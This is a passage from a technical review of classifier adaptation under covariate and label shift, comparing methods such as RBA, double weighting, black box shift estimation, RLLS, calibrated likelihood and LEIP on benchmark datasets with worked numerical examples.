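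### When RBA was too cautious, or not cautious enough

Liu and Ziebart designed a multiview version of RBA to be less cautious, using a separate ratio for features that shift little. They compared it with the original on 30 samples from each of four UCI datasets.

| Dataset | Uniform guess | RBA with views | RBA | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.585 | 1.039 | 1.105 | 1.385 | 1.299 |
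| Vertebral | 1.585 | 0.577 | 0.830 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam | 1.00 | 0.853 | 1.804 | 1.981 | 0.969 |

The multiview classifier had the lowest loss on all four datasets. On Vertebral, the original RBA classifier did far better than a uniform guess but slightly worse than both kinds of logistic regression.

Spam is a more serious exception, because the original classifier's loss was 1.804 bits, well above the 1-bit limit its guarantee is supposed to ensure. Covariate shift held by construction, since the sampling depended only on the inputs. But the guarantee also requires an accurate ratio and enough slack for sampling error, and with 57 features and 100 training examples, at least one of these conditions evidently failed. Where the estimated r(x) is large, the classifier's confident predictions can be wrong if the ratio or the source averages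 are inaccurate.

The multiview classifier also did better on documents with features from two languages, one of which changed between training and testing. There were six categories, so a uniform guess costs 2.58 bits. Across four pairs of languages, the original RBA classifier had losses of 2.38 to 2.54 bits, close to guessing, while the multiview version had losses of 1.69 to 1.96. Weighted logistic regression lost between 6.15 and 10.39 bits. The improvement came from relying on the language that had stayed the same, which the original classifier treated as part of one large shift. (Replacing English features with German ones probably changes p(y|x) too, so this is not a clean test of covariate shift.)

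Liu and Ziebart measured the gain in accuracy more directly with the version for 0-1 loss, comparing it with the same adversarial classifier trained to do well on the source.

| Dataset | Robust 0-1 | Same method without adaptation | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 83.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Vertebral | 82.3% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Vehicle | 54.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Spam | 75.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% |

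Adapting to the target raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points. The differences from the support vector machine, a standard classifier, were larger, partly because it was trained with a different loss. Weighting the support vector machine did not change its reported accuracy on any of the four datasets, so the weights may have had almost no effect in this setup.

### Double weighting

Segovia-Martín and colleagues compared the classification error of double weighting with that of other methods. They created 16 shifts by sampling four datasets unevenly, according to one of three features or a combination of features. This sampling biased both the source and the target. They added five tasks using newsgroup posts, with training and test posts from different times. They averaged each result over 100 random partitions. The averages below weight every scenario equally.

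| Method | Average error, 16 artificial shifts | Average error, 5 newsgroup tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full importance weights | 30.6% | 40.4% |
| Flattened weights | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| Weights from the relative ratio | 23.5% | 40.2% |
| Kernel mean matching | 25.6% | 38.4% |
| RBA | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| Double weighting, 0-1 loss | 23.0% | 17.0% |
| Double weighting, log loss | 23.3% | 17.0% |

Double weighting was best or tied for best in 17 of the 21 scenarios. RBA had a lower error than full importance weighting in 11 scenarios, a higher error in 8 and the same error in 2, so using the other ratio did not reliably make the predicted labels more accurate. RBA's largest gain was on one shift in a blood-donation dataset, where its error was 34%, compared with 55% for full weighting.

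On the artificial shifts, double weighting was only half a percentage point better than weights from the relative ratio, which also limit the influence of large importance weights. Most of the gain there seems to come from avoiding extreme weights, which does not require an adversary. The gap was much larger on the newsgroup tasks, where double weighting had errors of 11% to 22% and every rival had an error of at least 34% on each task. This gap may come partly from regularisation, because each task had 1,000 features and 1,000 training examples. The comparison also lacks an unweighted classifier on the real datasets, so it is unclear whether the rivals' weights helped or harmed.

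A simulation by Segovia-Martín and colleagues helps show why both weights are useful. They placed the inputs in two clusters and varied how much of the source and target fell in each. When the first cluster held 45% of the source and 95% of the target, RBA did poorly because r(x) was about 11 in the second cluster, which held 55% of the source but only 5% of the target. When the first cluster held 5% of the source and 55% of the target, weighted training did poorly because the few training examples in that cluster each had a weight of about 11. Double weighting adapted to both cases.

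### Robust predictions from deep networks

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, built an RBA classifier for photographs. One network produces features φ(x) and label scores, and a second network estimates the probability that an image comes from the source. The classifier multiplies the scores by the image's source probability divided by its target probability, which serves as r(x) in the RBA formula. If the second network gives an image a 90% probability of coming from the target, the classifier divides its scores by nine.

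The method trains both networks together. The second network learns from the classification loss as well as from separating source from target data, so its output is no longer a true density ratio. This lets the method adjust how cautious its predictions are to suit the task, but the minimax guarantee no longer applies as stated.

The method also uses regularisation of strength s, between 0 and 1, which replaces the true label's score a with (a + s)/(1 + s) during training. At s = 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 3 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.6, which discourages extreme confidence. At test time the same change applies to every label, so the added constant cancels and the scores are divided by 1 + s. This lowers confidence using the same factor for every image, while the ratio adjusts each image separately.

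Wang and colleagues report better calibration than ordinary training and temperature scaling on three collections of images (Office31, Office-Home and VisDA). This alone does not settle the dispute over pessimism, because a uniform guess is also perfectly calibrated when the classes are equally common. Their results on later training are more informative. In self-training, an algorithm labels the target images for which its predictions are most confident, adds them to the training data and repeats. Multiplying an image's scores by r(x) leaves its most probable label unchanged but changes which images the algorithm selects first. They report that this improved results on hard VisDA examples by 6%. When they added the method to FixMatch, which also learns from its own confident labels, accuracy under a shift rose by 17% in relative terms.

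Anqi Liu, who developed the RBA classifier with Brian Ziebart, is an author of all these studies, which date from 2014 to 2023. Tests by other researchers against stronger baselines would be more convincing.

### When caution is worth its cost

Liu and colleagues recommend robust methods when safety matters and the shift is large. The benefit depends on whether someone can act on the uncertainty. Suppose a system can either label a case or refer it to a person, with a loss of 1 for each referral and 10 for each wrong label. Unweighted training on Segment gives 70% accuracy. An overconfident classifier with that accuracy would label every case and have an average loss of 3, while a classifier too doubtful to label anything would refer every case and have an average loss of 1.

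If the loss for a wrong label is only 2, labelling every case becomes better than referring every case to a person. The average loss from labelling is then 0.6, while the loss from referral is still 1. Referring every case wastes the person's time on cases that the classifier would usually label correctly.

When the system must choose a label for every input, as in sorting mail automatically, its confidence doesn't affect the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 10 per error, kernel RBA's 71% accuracy on Segment would reduce the average penalty from 3 to 2.9. Accuracy is the right measure for comparing methods in such uses, and it makes a much weaker case for RBA over unweighted training than log loss does.

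## What MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments show under label shift

Researchers usually test estimators of class weights on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Both collections have ten classes of roughly equal size, so researchers have to create the shift by sampling some classes more often than others. They then know the true weights and can measure how far off the estimates are.

### Four ways to simulate a shift

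- In **knock-out shift**, the researcher removes a fraction δ of one class from the source. At δ = 0.5, a class falls from about 10% of the source to about 5%.
- In **tweak-one shift**, one class gets probability ρ and the other nine share the rest equally. With ρ = 0.1 there is no shift, and with ρ = 0.9 each of the other classes has about 1.1%.
- In **minority-class shift**, several classes get the same small probability and the others share the rest equally. If five classes have 1% each, the other five have 19% each.
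- In **Dirichlet shift**, the researcher draws all ten proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of proportions. A smaller parameter α means a larger shift. The standard deviation of a class's share is 21 percentage points at α = 0.1, 9 at α = 1 and 3 at α = 10.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) includes some example draws. With α = 0.1, four classes make up almost 99% of the sample drawn. With α = 10, each class makes up between 6% and 13%.

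Whether the source or the target is uneven also matters. With a balanced source, no weight exceeds 10 and every class has plenty of labelled examples. If five source classes have only 1% each and the target is balanced, 1,000 labelled examples include about 10 from each rare class. Each of those examples has a weight of 10, and the effective sample size is about 190.

Accuracy is misleading when the target's classes are uneven in size. If 90% of the target belongs to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class is 90% accurate, though it gets every example of the other nine classes wrong. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues so also report macro F1, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), where precision is the share of predictions of that class that are right and recall is the share of that class's examples that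 the classifier finds. The constant classifier scores 0.95 on the common class and 0 on the others, so its macro F1 is about 0.09.

### Early tests of black box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues first tested whether a classifier's predicted labels reveal label shift. They divided the MNIST training images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, and removed some of the images of the digit 5 from the training and validation sets. They then trained a small network with 256 hidden units for five epochs, and compared its predicted labels on the validation and test sets with a standard two-sample test.

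When there was no shift, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When half of the 5s were removed, it detected the shift more often than a kernel test that compared the images directly, and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels. Training the network further made the test more sensitive, as the theory predicts.

Lipton and colleagues mainly compared the weight estimates from their method, black box shift estimation, with those from a version of kernel mean matching that estimates one weight per class instead of one per example. The kernel method has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every example, so doubling the sample multiplies the computation by about eight. They could not run it on more than about 8,000 examples, and they ran it only 5 times per setting, compared with 20 for their own method. Within that range, the error of black box shift estimation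 fell faster than the kernel method's as the sample grew. On extremely small samples, black box shift estimation did worse because it uses half of the labelled data to train the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, which was too large for the kernel method, they compared weighted with unweighted training. They trained the same kind of small network for ten epochs, with tweak-one shifts for every class and Dirichlet shifts from α = 1,000 down to 0.001. They report that the weights improved predictions, but they measured only overall accuracy, so the results don't show how accurate the predictions were for rare classes. A network this simple also recognises photographs poorly. Knowing the class proportions helps more when the image leaves the label uncertain, so a stronger network might gain less from the correction.

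### RLLS with larger networks and fewer target examples

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues used ResNet-18, a much stronger 18-layer network, as the final CIFAR-10 classifier. They drew 10,000 source and 10,000 target examples, with 20 datasets for each setting. Under large shifts, they report that RLLS estimated the weights with up to an order of magnitude less error than earlier methods, and that its accuracy and F1 were up to 20% higher. At α = 0.01, where almost all target examples belong to one or two classes, all the methods had high accuracy, but RLLS had a clearly higher F1 score than black box shift estimation or unweighted training.

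A study on MNIST shows when estimated weights are worth using. The source had 1,000 examples, with five classes at 1% each, and the target was balanced. The best choice depended on the number of unlabelled target examples:

| Target examples | Most accurate training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Unweighted |
| 10 to 500 | Partly weighted (λ between 0 and 1) |
| More than 1,000 | Fully weighted |

The bound on target loss favours either no weighting or full weighting, even in the middle of this range, where partial weighting did best. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues repeated the study using three classifiers to estimate the weights, each trained on more uneven data than the last. The worse the classifier, the more target examples full weighting needed before it outperformed the alternatives.

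Unweighted training sometimes beat both RLLS and black box shift estimation, for example on MNIST when several classes each made up 1% of the source data and both methods estimated the weights badly. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a Dirichlet shift in the source, even the true weights gave about the same accuracy as no weights, so a better estimator could not have helped. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that larger weights did not make up for removing examples of a class.

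The penalty may have worked best at only about a hundredth of its theoretical value because the full value is too large when some classes are rare. With 10,000 labelled examples for estimating the weights, the theoretical penalty is about 0.035. If the rarest class makes up 1% of the source data, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix can't exceed 0.01, however good the classifier is. The full penalty would then shrink the rare classes' weights, which most need to be large. A hundredth of the penalty would usually change nothing, so RLLS's large gains over black box shift estimation probably come from settings where the confusion matrix was close to singular.

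All these results date from 2018 and 2019 and come from small networks and small images. Neither team compared its method with the older likelihood method.

### Likelihood methods with calibrated probabilities

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) made that comparison in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ran ten trials with each. Each trial used n held-out source images to calibrate the network and estimate its confusion matrix, plus n target images. The table gives the median squared error of the weights, averaged over classes and multiplied by 1,000. Both matrix methods average predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted labels, which made them more accurate.

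| Method | α = 0.1, n = 2,000 | α = 0.1, n = 8,000 | α = 10, n = 2,000 | α = 10, n = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift estimation | 3.09 | 0.92 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| RLLS | 3.16 | 0.90 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Likelihood, no calibration | 10.49 | 7.95 | 1.91 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood, temperature scaling | 9.44 | 6.93 | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Likelihood, bias-corrected scaling | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.47 |

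Under the large shift, the uncalibrated likelihood method had the highest error, and four times as much data reduced it by only a quarter, as expected if miscalibration biases the estimates. Ordinary temperature scaling, which has no per-class constants, hardly helped. Adding those constants cut the error to about an eighth of the matrix methods' at n = 2,000 and a quarter at n = 8,000. Under the mild shift, the choice of method made little difference.

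RLLS and black box shift estimation had almost identical errors, as expected given the small penalty in RLLS's published code. They differed on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the 10,000 entries of the confusion matrix had to be estimated from at most 10,000 images. At α = 0.1 and n = 7,000, the errors (not multiplied by 1,000) were 0.53 for black box shift estimation, 0.34 for RLLS and 0.11 for the likelihood method with bias-corrected scaling. But at α = 10 and n = 10,000, RLLS with the same calibration had a lower error than the calibrated likelihood method, 0.073 compared with 0.088.

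Alexandari and colleagues also used eye photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, in which 73% of the source images were healthy. These data are closer to the medical cases that motivate the label shift assumption, although the researchers still created the shift by resampling. When they reduced the healthy share to 50% and used 500 images for calibration, the calibrated likelihood method had an error of 0.40, compared with 0.87 for RLLS. The likelihood method also raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

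On CIFAR-10, correcting the calibrated probabilities with Bayes' rule raised accuracy by about 5.8 points at α = 0.1, 2.1 at α = 1 and 0.8 at α = 10. On CIFAR-100, the gains were about 24 points at α = 0.1 and still 21 at α = 10, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the change in class proportions.

These accuracy figures cover only the likelihood method. Alexandari and colleagues did not retrain networks with the weights from the other two methods because doing so would have taken too much computation, and they doubted that it would work well in deep networks. The comparison therefore shows which method estimates the weights best, but not which produces the best classifier after retraining.

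Garg and colleagues confirmed the main result with 100 datasets per setting and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The matrix methods had 2 to 10 times the squared error of the calibrated likelihood method, and the gap was largest under extreme shifts. The team included Zachary Lipton, who helped develop black box shift estimation, so the result does not come only from supporters of the likelihood method.

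### Updating the proportions one image at a time

The newest method in these comparisons is LEIP, which stands for label shift estimation with incremental prior update. Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that an accurate classifier's most confident predictions are nearly always right. The method has four steps:

1. Find the class with the lowest recall on held-out source data. If its recall is 80%, accept the predicted labels of the 80% of target images with the most confident predictions.
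2. Take the remaining image with the most confident prediction, and correct its probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the class shares among the labels accepted so far as the target proportions.
3. Accept the label that is now most probable, update the class shares, and repeat step 2 until no images remain.
4. Correct the original probabilities of every target image with the final shares, and count the most probable labels. These counts are the estimate.

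Suppose the source classes are balanced and the network gives an image a 55% probability of being a cat and a 45% probability of being a dog. If 5% of the accepted labels so far are cats and 20% are dogs, the corrected probability of "dog" is 0.45 × 0.20/(0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.05), or about 77%. The image is then counted as a dog, which slightly raises the share of dogs used to correct the next prediction.

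LEIP uses only the most probable label, so it can tolerate some errors in the probabilities, whereas errors affect the likelihood method's estimate because it averages the probabilities. However, LEIP relies on images that nearly determine their labels. In the disease example with a single symptom, the probability of disease never exceeds 34% even after a perfect correction, so LEIP would label everyone healthy and estimate a prevalence of zero instead of 5%, no matter how many patients the clinic had.

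Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 random targets for each α, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a two-layer network for MNIST. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 held-out images for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST. All methods except simple counting use bias-corrected scaling.

| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, α = 10 | MNIST, α = 0.1 | MNIST, α = 10 |
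|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 50.1 | 1.30 | 12.0 | 0.48 |
| RLLS | 4.66 | 1.38 | 2.60 | 0.69 |
| Likelihood | 3.16 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| LEIP | 2.07 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

LEIP beat the likelihood method in all four settings, by 71% on CIFAR-10 under the mild shift but by 7% on MNIST under the large one. The choice of calibration could matter more than the choice between these two methods. With vector scaling, which also gives each class its own scaling factor, the errors on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 fell to 0.89 for the likelihood method and 0.78 for LEIP. Without calibration, they rose to 14.1 and 12.6, and RLLS did better than both, with an error of 5.3. On MNIST under the mild shift, counting the predicted labels had the lowest error in the table.

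The ranking also depends on how the source class shares used in the weights are computed. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed Alexandari and colleagues in averaging the network's probabilities over the held-out images. When they counted those images' true labels instead, the errors for the uncalibrated network on MNIST at α = 0.1 fell from 2.99 to 0.28 for the likelihood method and from 3.14 to 0.26 for LEIP. Both were then far below RLLS's 2.62, so neither method needed calibration to beat RLLS.

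The choice makes almost no difference with bias-corrected scaling. Fitting a constant for each class makes the average probabilities match the label counts on the held-out images, so both calculations give the same source shares. Part of the benefit of this kind of calibration in the earlier comparisons may therefore have come from correcting the source shares. (A few of RLLS's errors at α = 1 also differ between the two sets of results, although RLLS doesn't use these shares, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.)

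Better weights did not improve the classifiers much. At α = 0.1, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but significantly lowered the average recall across classes. At larger α, accuracy did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective.

The drop in average recall should be expected, however. Label shift leaves a fixed classifier's recall in each class unchanged, so its average recall equals its accuracy on a target with balanced classes. A good classifier trained on a balanced source is already suited to such a target. Correcting it for a target where some classes are rare makes it predict those classes less often, which raises accuracy on the actual target but lowers recall for the rare classes. An analyst who cares equally about every class should not make this correction, even with perfect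 weights.

### What resampling can and cannot test

Resampling is a good test of statistical error. Random sampling within each class makes the label shift assumption true by construction, and the researcher can vary the size of the shift, the number of examples and the quality of the classifier.

How researchers draw the samples can still affect the results. Alexandari and colleagues sampled target images with replacement. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so if one class makes up 44% of 8,000 target examples, each of its images appears about 3.5 times on average. Such a sample is less varied than 8,000 new photographs would be.

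Zhang and colleagues sampled without replacement to avoid repeated images, so the size of the target set depends on the shift. With about 3,000 test images per class, the target set can have at most about 6,800 images if the largest class has a 44% share, and about 23,000 if it has a 13% share. Differences in results between values of α therefore partly reflect different sample sizes.

Most of these tests also start from a balanced source, which makes the weights easier to estimate than in a hospital where one patient in a thousand has the disease. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on relatively small datasets and rarely considering uneven training data. It cites MAPLS, which combines the likelihood with a prior over the class proportions and outperformed black box shift estimation and RLLS on CIFAR-100,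 ImageNet and versions of both with many rare classes.

Resampling cannot show whether label shift holds in a real application. When pneumonia becomes more common in a clinic, the patients may also be older, the infection may be a different strain, or the clinic may have bought a new X-ray machine. Each of these changes the images within a class, and resampled digits include no such changes. For this reason, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues drew no general conclusion about real data, which they said usually do not satisfy the assumption.

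## What happens when the ratio or the assumed shift is wrong

An analyst with a real target knows neither the true weights nor which kind of shift has occurred, whereas a researcher who resamples digits knows both. Under covariate shift, weighted training and RBA both use an estimated density ratio, and their guarantees assume that p(y|x) has not changed. More unlabelled data can reduce the error in the ratio, but the guarantees still don't apply if p(y|x) has changed.

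### Why the ratio is hard to estimate

The ratio depends on every input that shifts, and small errors add up across inputs. Suppose an analyst estimates it with a logistic regression that separates source from target, and the inputs are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, the typical error in log w(x) is 0.1 times the square root of the number of inputs. The estimated weight is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 with 20 inputs, and about 16 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

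A classifier can also separate source from target almost as well as possible and still give poor weights. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, prove a bound that relates the two errors. If every true and estimated weight lies between 1/B and B, and the classifier's log loss is ε nats above the lowest possible, then

E_p|ŵ(x) − w(x)| ≤ 2(1 + B)√(Bε).

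For ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.2 when B = 4 but about 20 when B = 100. A bound of 20 is useless because the average weight is only 1.

### What a wrong ratio does to each method

In weighted training, a wrong ratio changes how much each error counts. As with clipped weights, the estimated loss of a fixed predictor is off by E_p[(ŵ − w)ℓ] on average. In the example with two groups whose mean outcomes are 0 and 1, the correct weights are 0.25 for group A and 4 for group B. If the analyst instead estimates 0.75 and 2, the weighted source is 60% group A and 40% group B, so a model that predicts one constant predicts 0.4 instead of 0.8. Its target error is 0.32, twice the lowest that a constant prediction can achieve.

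In RBA classification, a wrong ratio changes how confident the predictions are. The same estimates give r = 1.33 for group A and 0.5 for group B, but the true values are 4 and 0.25. With 89.8% positives in the source and one feature, the classifier predicts 94% positives for group A and 74% for group B, instead of 98% and 56%. The entropy of these predictions on the target is 0.73 bits, which the analyst would take as an upper limit on the loss. If group A is entirely positive and group B is 49% positive, the actual loss is 0.97 bits, so the guarantee fails. If both groups have 89.8% positives, the wrong ratio lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.57 bits.

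Multiplying the whole ratio by a constant harms neither method if the parameters are not penalized. RBA's θ adjusts to cancel the constant, and in weighted training the constant rescales every loss equally.

Liu and colleagues were studying the classifier, not density estimation, so they left inaccurate ratios in high dimensions to future work and preferred small datasets. Apart from MNIST, their datasets had between 7 and 36 input variables. They also note that the penalty in the logistic regression used to estimate the ratio strongly affects the estimate. A very heavy penalty makes the ratio nearly constant, which turns RBA into ordinary logistic regression. Tuning the penalty therefore also changes how cautious the predictions are, and a good fit to the source and target inputs doesn't guarantee the right level of caution for the labels.

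### Weighting in a learned space

Many inputs may shift without having any bearing on the label. Jiao and colleagues avoid estimating their contribution to the ratio by first compressing the inputs. Their method has three stages, each using separate data:

1. Train a network R on labelled source examples to turn each input into a short list of numbers. The training rewards statistical dependence between R(x) and the label, and penalises departures of R(x) from a standard normal distribution.
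2. Train a classifier to separate source from target using only R(x), and convert its probabilities into weights.
3. Train the final predictor on R(x), with these weights on the source examples.

The method relies on R being **sufficient**, which means that once R(x) is known, the rest of x contains no further information about the label. The weight in the learned space is then the average of the original weights over all source inputs with the same R(x):

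w_R(u) = E_p[w(x) | R(x) = u].

Averaging removes the variation that has nothing to do with the label, and sufficiency ensures that it leaves the expected target loss unchanged. Consider again the 20 independent inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation, which reduced 1,000 examples to an effective sample size of about 7. If only one of these inputs affects the label and R keeps just that one, the effective sample size is 779. (The theorems of Jiao and colleagues require bounded weights, so they don't cover these normal distributions, but the averaging identity does.)

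Estimating the ratio in fewer dimensions can also help considerably. If the functions involved are equally smooth and there are about n labelled and n unlabelled examples, the bound on excess target loss shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness and d is the number of dimensions in which the analyst estimates the ratio. At β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as much data for d = 20 but only 8 times as much for d = 2. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may not differ this much.

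Jiao and colleagues also analyze a model in which one unknown input affects the label, the others are irrelevant, and the final predictor is a constant. For large samples, each irrelevant input whose shift has strength τ, between −1 and 1, multiplies the excess loss of ordinary weighting by 1 + τ²/3. With 19 irrelevant inputs at τ = 0.9, the combined factor is about 94. Weighting in the learned space avoids this factor, but the first stage in this model only has to pick the right input from a list, which is much easier than training a network to find a sufficient representation.

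If the representation R is insufficient, covariate shift can hold for the original inputs but not for R(x). Suppose a disease depends on age and smoking, but R keeps only age. If people of the same age smoke more in the target, the probability of disease given age is higher there, even though the probability given both age and smoking is the same. The general bound has one term for this mismatch and another for the lost information. The fast rate above assumes that the learned representation is exactly sufficient. When Jiao and colleagues replace this assumption with weaker conditions, the error from learning R still depends on the original number of inputs, which moves much of the difficulty from the second stage to the first.

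They compared four variants on six datasets. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Learned features, learned-space weights | Learned features, original-space weights | Learned features, no weights | Original inputs and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
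| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Learned-space weights did best on all six datasets, but on most of them learning features made a bigger difference than changing the weights. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/64 for breast cancer and 1/30 for Haberman, so the lead over the next-best variant could be a single patient on each. The experiments also used flattened weights, which the convergence theorems do not cover.

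Office-Caltech is the only one of the six with a natural shift. It contains photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, including a webcam and Amazon's product pages. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between sources may not be pure covariate shift. They trained on three sources and tested on the fourth. When the networks started from random parameters, their method was more accurate than unweighted training on every target, with 77% against 59% on Amazon. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, it was the most accurate method on one target but less accurate than all ten alternatives on the other three, including Amazon, where it reached 86% and unweighted training reached 96%. For photographs like these, good pretrained features seem to matter more than the correction.

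### Treating label shift as covariate shift

Even an exact ratio doesn't help if the assumed shift is wrong. Suppose 10% of source patients have pneumonia, and 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it have a cough. In an epidemic, the share with pneumonia rises to 40% while both cough rates stay the same. The probability of pneumonia then rises from 31% to 73% for patients with a cough, and from 2.7% to 14% for those without.

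An analyst who assumes covariate shift sees that coughs have become more common (44% of patients instead of 26%) and gives coughing patients a weight of 0.44/0.26 = 1.7. Sick and healthy patients who cough get the same weight, so a model that fits separate probabilities for patients with and without a cough still predicts a 31% chance of disease for those who cough and 2.7% for those who don't. It therefore labels everyone healthy and is wrong for 40% of the target, compared with 20% if the probabilities were corrected for label shift. Log loss is 1.04 bits without the label-shift correction, slightly worse than a uniform guess, and 0.70 bits with it.

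RBA doesn't protect against this mistake, because its adversary must match statistics of the source labels. With one feature for each symptom, the adversary has to use the old label probabilities and can't choose the true ones. The computed limit on the loss is therefore 0.49 bits, less than half the actual loss.

The opposite mistake is just as serious. If coughs become more common for some other reason and p(y|x) stays the same, only 15% of the target is sick. An analyst who assumes label shift would estimate that 40% is sick and diagnose everyone with a cough, which gives an error of 32% instead of 15%.

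### When label shift holds only approximately

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues extend their bound on target loss to cases where the distribution of inputs within each class also changes. They add the term

**2(1 + λ) · E_q|1 − p(x|y)/q(x|y)|**,

where λ is the fraction of the estimated shift that the analyst uses in the weights. The expectation adds up the absolute differences between the source and target distributions within each class, then averages over the target classes. More data does not reduce it.

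If 90% of the sick in the target have a cough instead of 80%, the differences for the sick add up to 0.2. The sick make up 40% of the target, so the expectation is 0.08, and the added term is 0.32 with full weighting or 0.16 with none. The analyst would moderately overestimate the share of the target that is sick, at 47% instead of 40%.

With a weak classifier, however, the added term seems too small. Suppose both classes are equally common in the source and target, and the classifier used to estimate the weights labels 51% of positives and 49% of negatives as positive. If both rates rise by one percentage point in the target, the estimated share of positives rises from 50% to 100%. Weighted training would then give every negative example zero weight, which could raise the final classifier's error by up to 50 percentage points, while the added term is only 0.08. Fully accounting for the deviation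 would probably require dividing it by σ_min, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, as the bounds on sampling error do.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy for when the analyst knows what else has changed. Symptoms may depend on a patient's city and living conditions as well as on the disease. If the analyst observes these attributes, the distribution of symptoms only has to stay the same among patients who share both the disease and the attributes.

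### Checking the assumption against target inputs

If label shift holds, weighting the source examples by class should reproduce the distribution of target inputs. Lipton and colleagues propose comparing the two in a kernel's feature space:

‖(1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(yᵢ) φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ)‖².

If the assumption is a good approximation, this distance should be about as large as the sampling error, including the error in the estimated weights.

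The check needs features that weren't used to estimate the weights. If cough is the only symptom recorded, some share of sick patients fits almost any change in the cough rate exactly, so the check passes almost regardless of whether the assumed shift is right. Suppose the clinic also records fever, which 70% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have in the source. If 40% of target patients are sick, as estimated from the cough rate, about 34% should have a fever. If only 20% do, the estimate from the fever rate is that 17% are sick, and no single share fits both rates.

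Passing the check doesn't prove that label shift holds, since within-class changes can cancel out in the overall distribution. Covariate shift allows any change in q(x), so unlabelled inputs can't contradict it, though they can show that the source fails to cover the target. Lipton and colleagues point out that neither assumption is true when an unobserved variable affects both x and y, though label shift may still be a useful approximation.

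### RLSbench

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when both the class proportions and the inputs within each class change. They call this relaxed label shift, and assume that the proportions may change by any amount but the changes within each class are small. Their example is Covid-19, where the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus.

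They used 14 datasets of images, text and tables, which gave 56 pairs of source and target. The within-class changes were mostly natural, such as differences between hospitals in a tumour-detection task and between years in a task predicting hospital readmissions. The class proportions changed little in these data, so they resampled the targets at four levels of severity and kept the original proportions as a fifth setting. With two random draws for each, this made 560 pairs. They left the source proportions alone because an analyst can often choose the training data but not the target.

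They trained more than 30,000 models on these pairs, using 13 methods of adapting to unlabelled target data. Some make source and target features more similar, some train on the model's own predicted labels, and some adjust a few parameters of an already trained model. Many beat ordinary training on source data when the class proportions stayed the same, but as the proportions changed more, their accuracy often fell below that of ordinary training.

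Matching features can fail when the class proportions differ between source and target. If cats make up 50% of the source images and 90% of the target images, and the rest are dogs, the two sets of features can match only if 40% of the target images are cats that the network represents as dogs.

Garg and colleagues recommend a correction that works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source so that all classes are equally common.
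2. Before each pass through the data, label the target inputs with the current classifier, and resample them so that the predicted classes are equally common.
3. Train for one pass with the chosen adaptation method.
4. After the last pass, estimate the target's class proportions, multiply the classifier's probabilities by them, and rescale.

The last step is the Bayes correction for label shift. Because the source classes are now equally common, each class's weight is proportional to its share of the target.

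When class proportions changed a lot, the correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. When they did not change, it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Several standard methods then clearly outperformed ordinary source training, but methods that other researchers had designed specifically for this kind of shift often did not.

These results support correcting for class proportions even when label shift holds only roughly. Lipton and colleagues had already recommended their method as one of the first things to try in such cases. But the benchmark's changes in proportions were still artificial, so it does not show how often proportions in real target data change enough for the correction to matter.

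### Choosing a method without target labels

Garg and colleagues report that many studies of adaptation tune their methods using labelled target data, which an analyst would not have. This tuning can make a method look better than it would be in practice.

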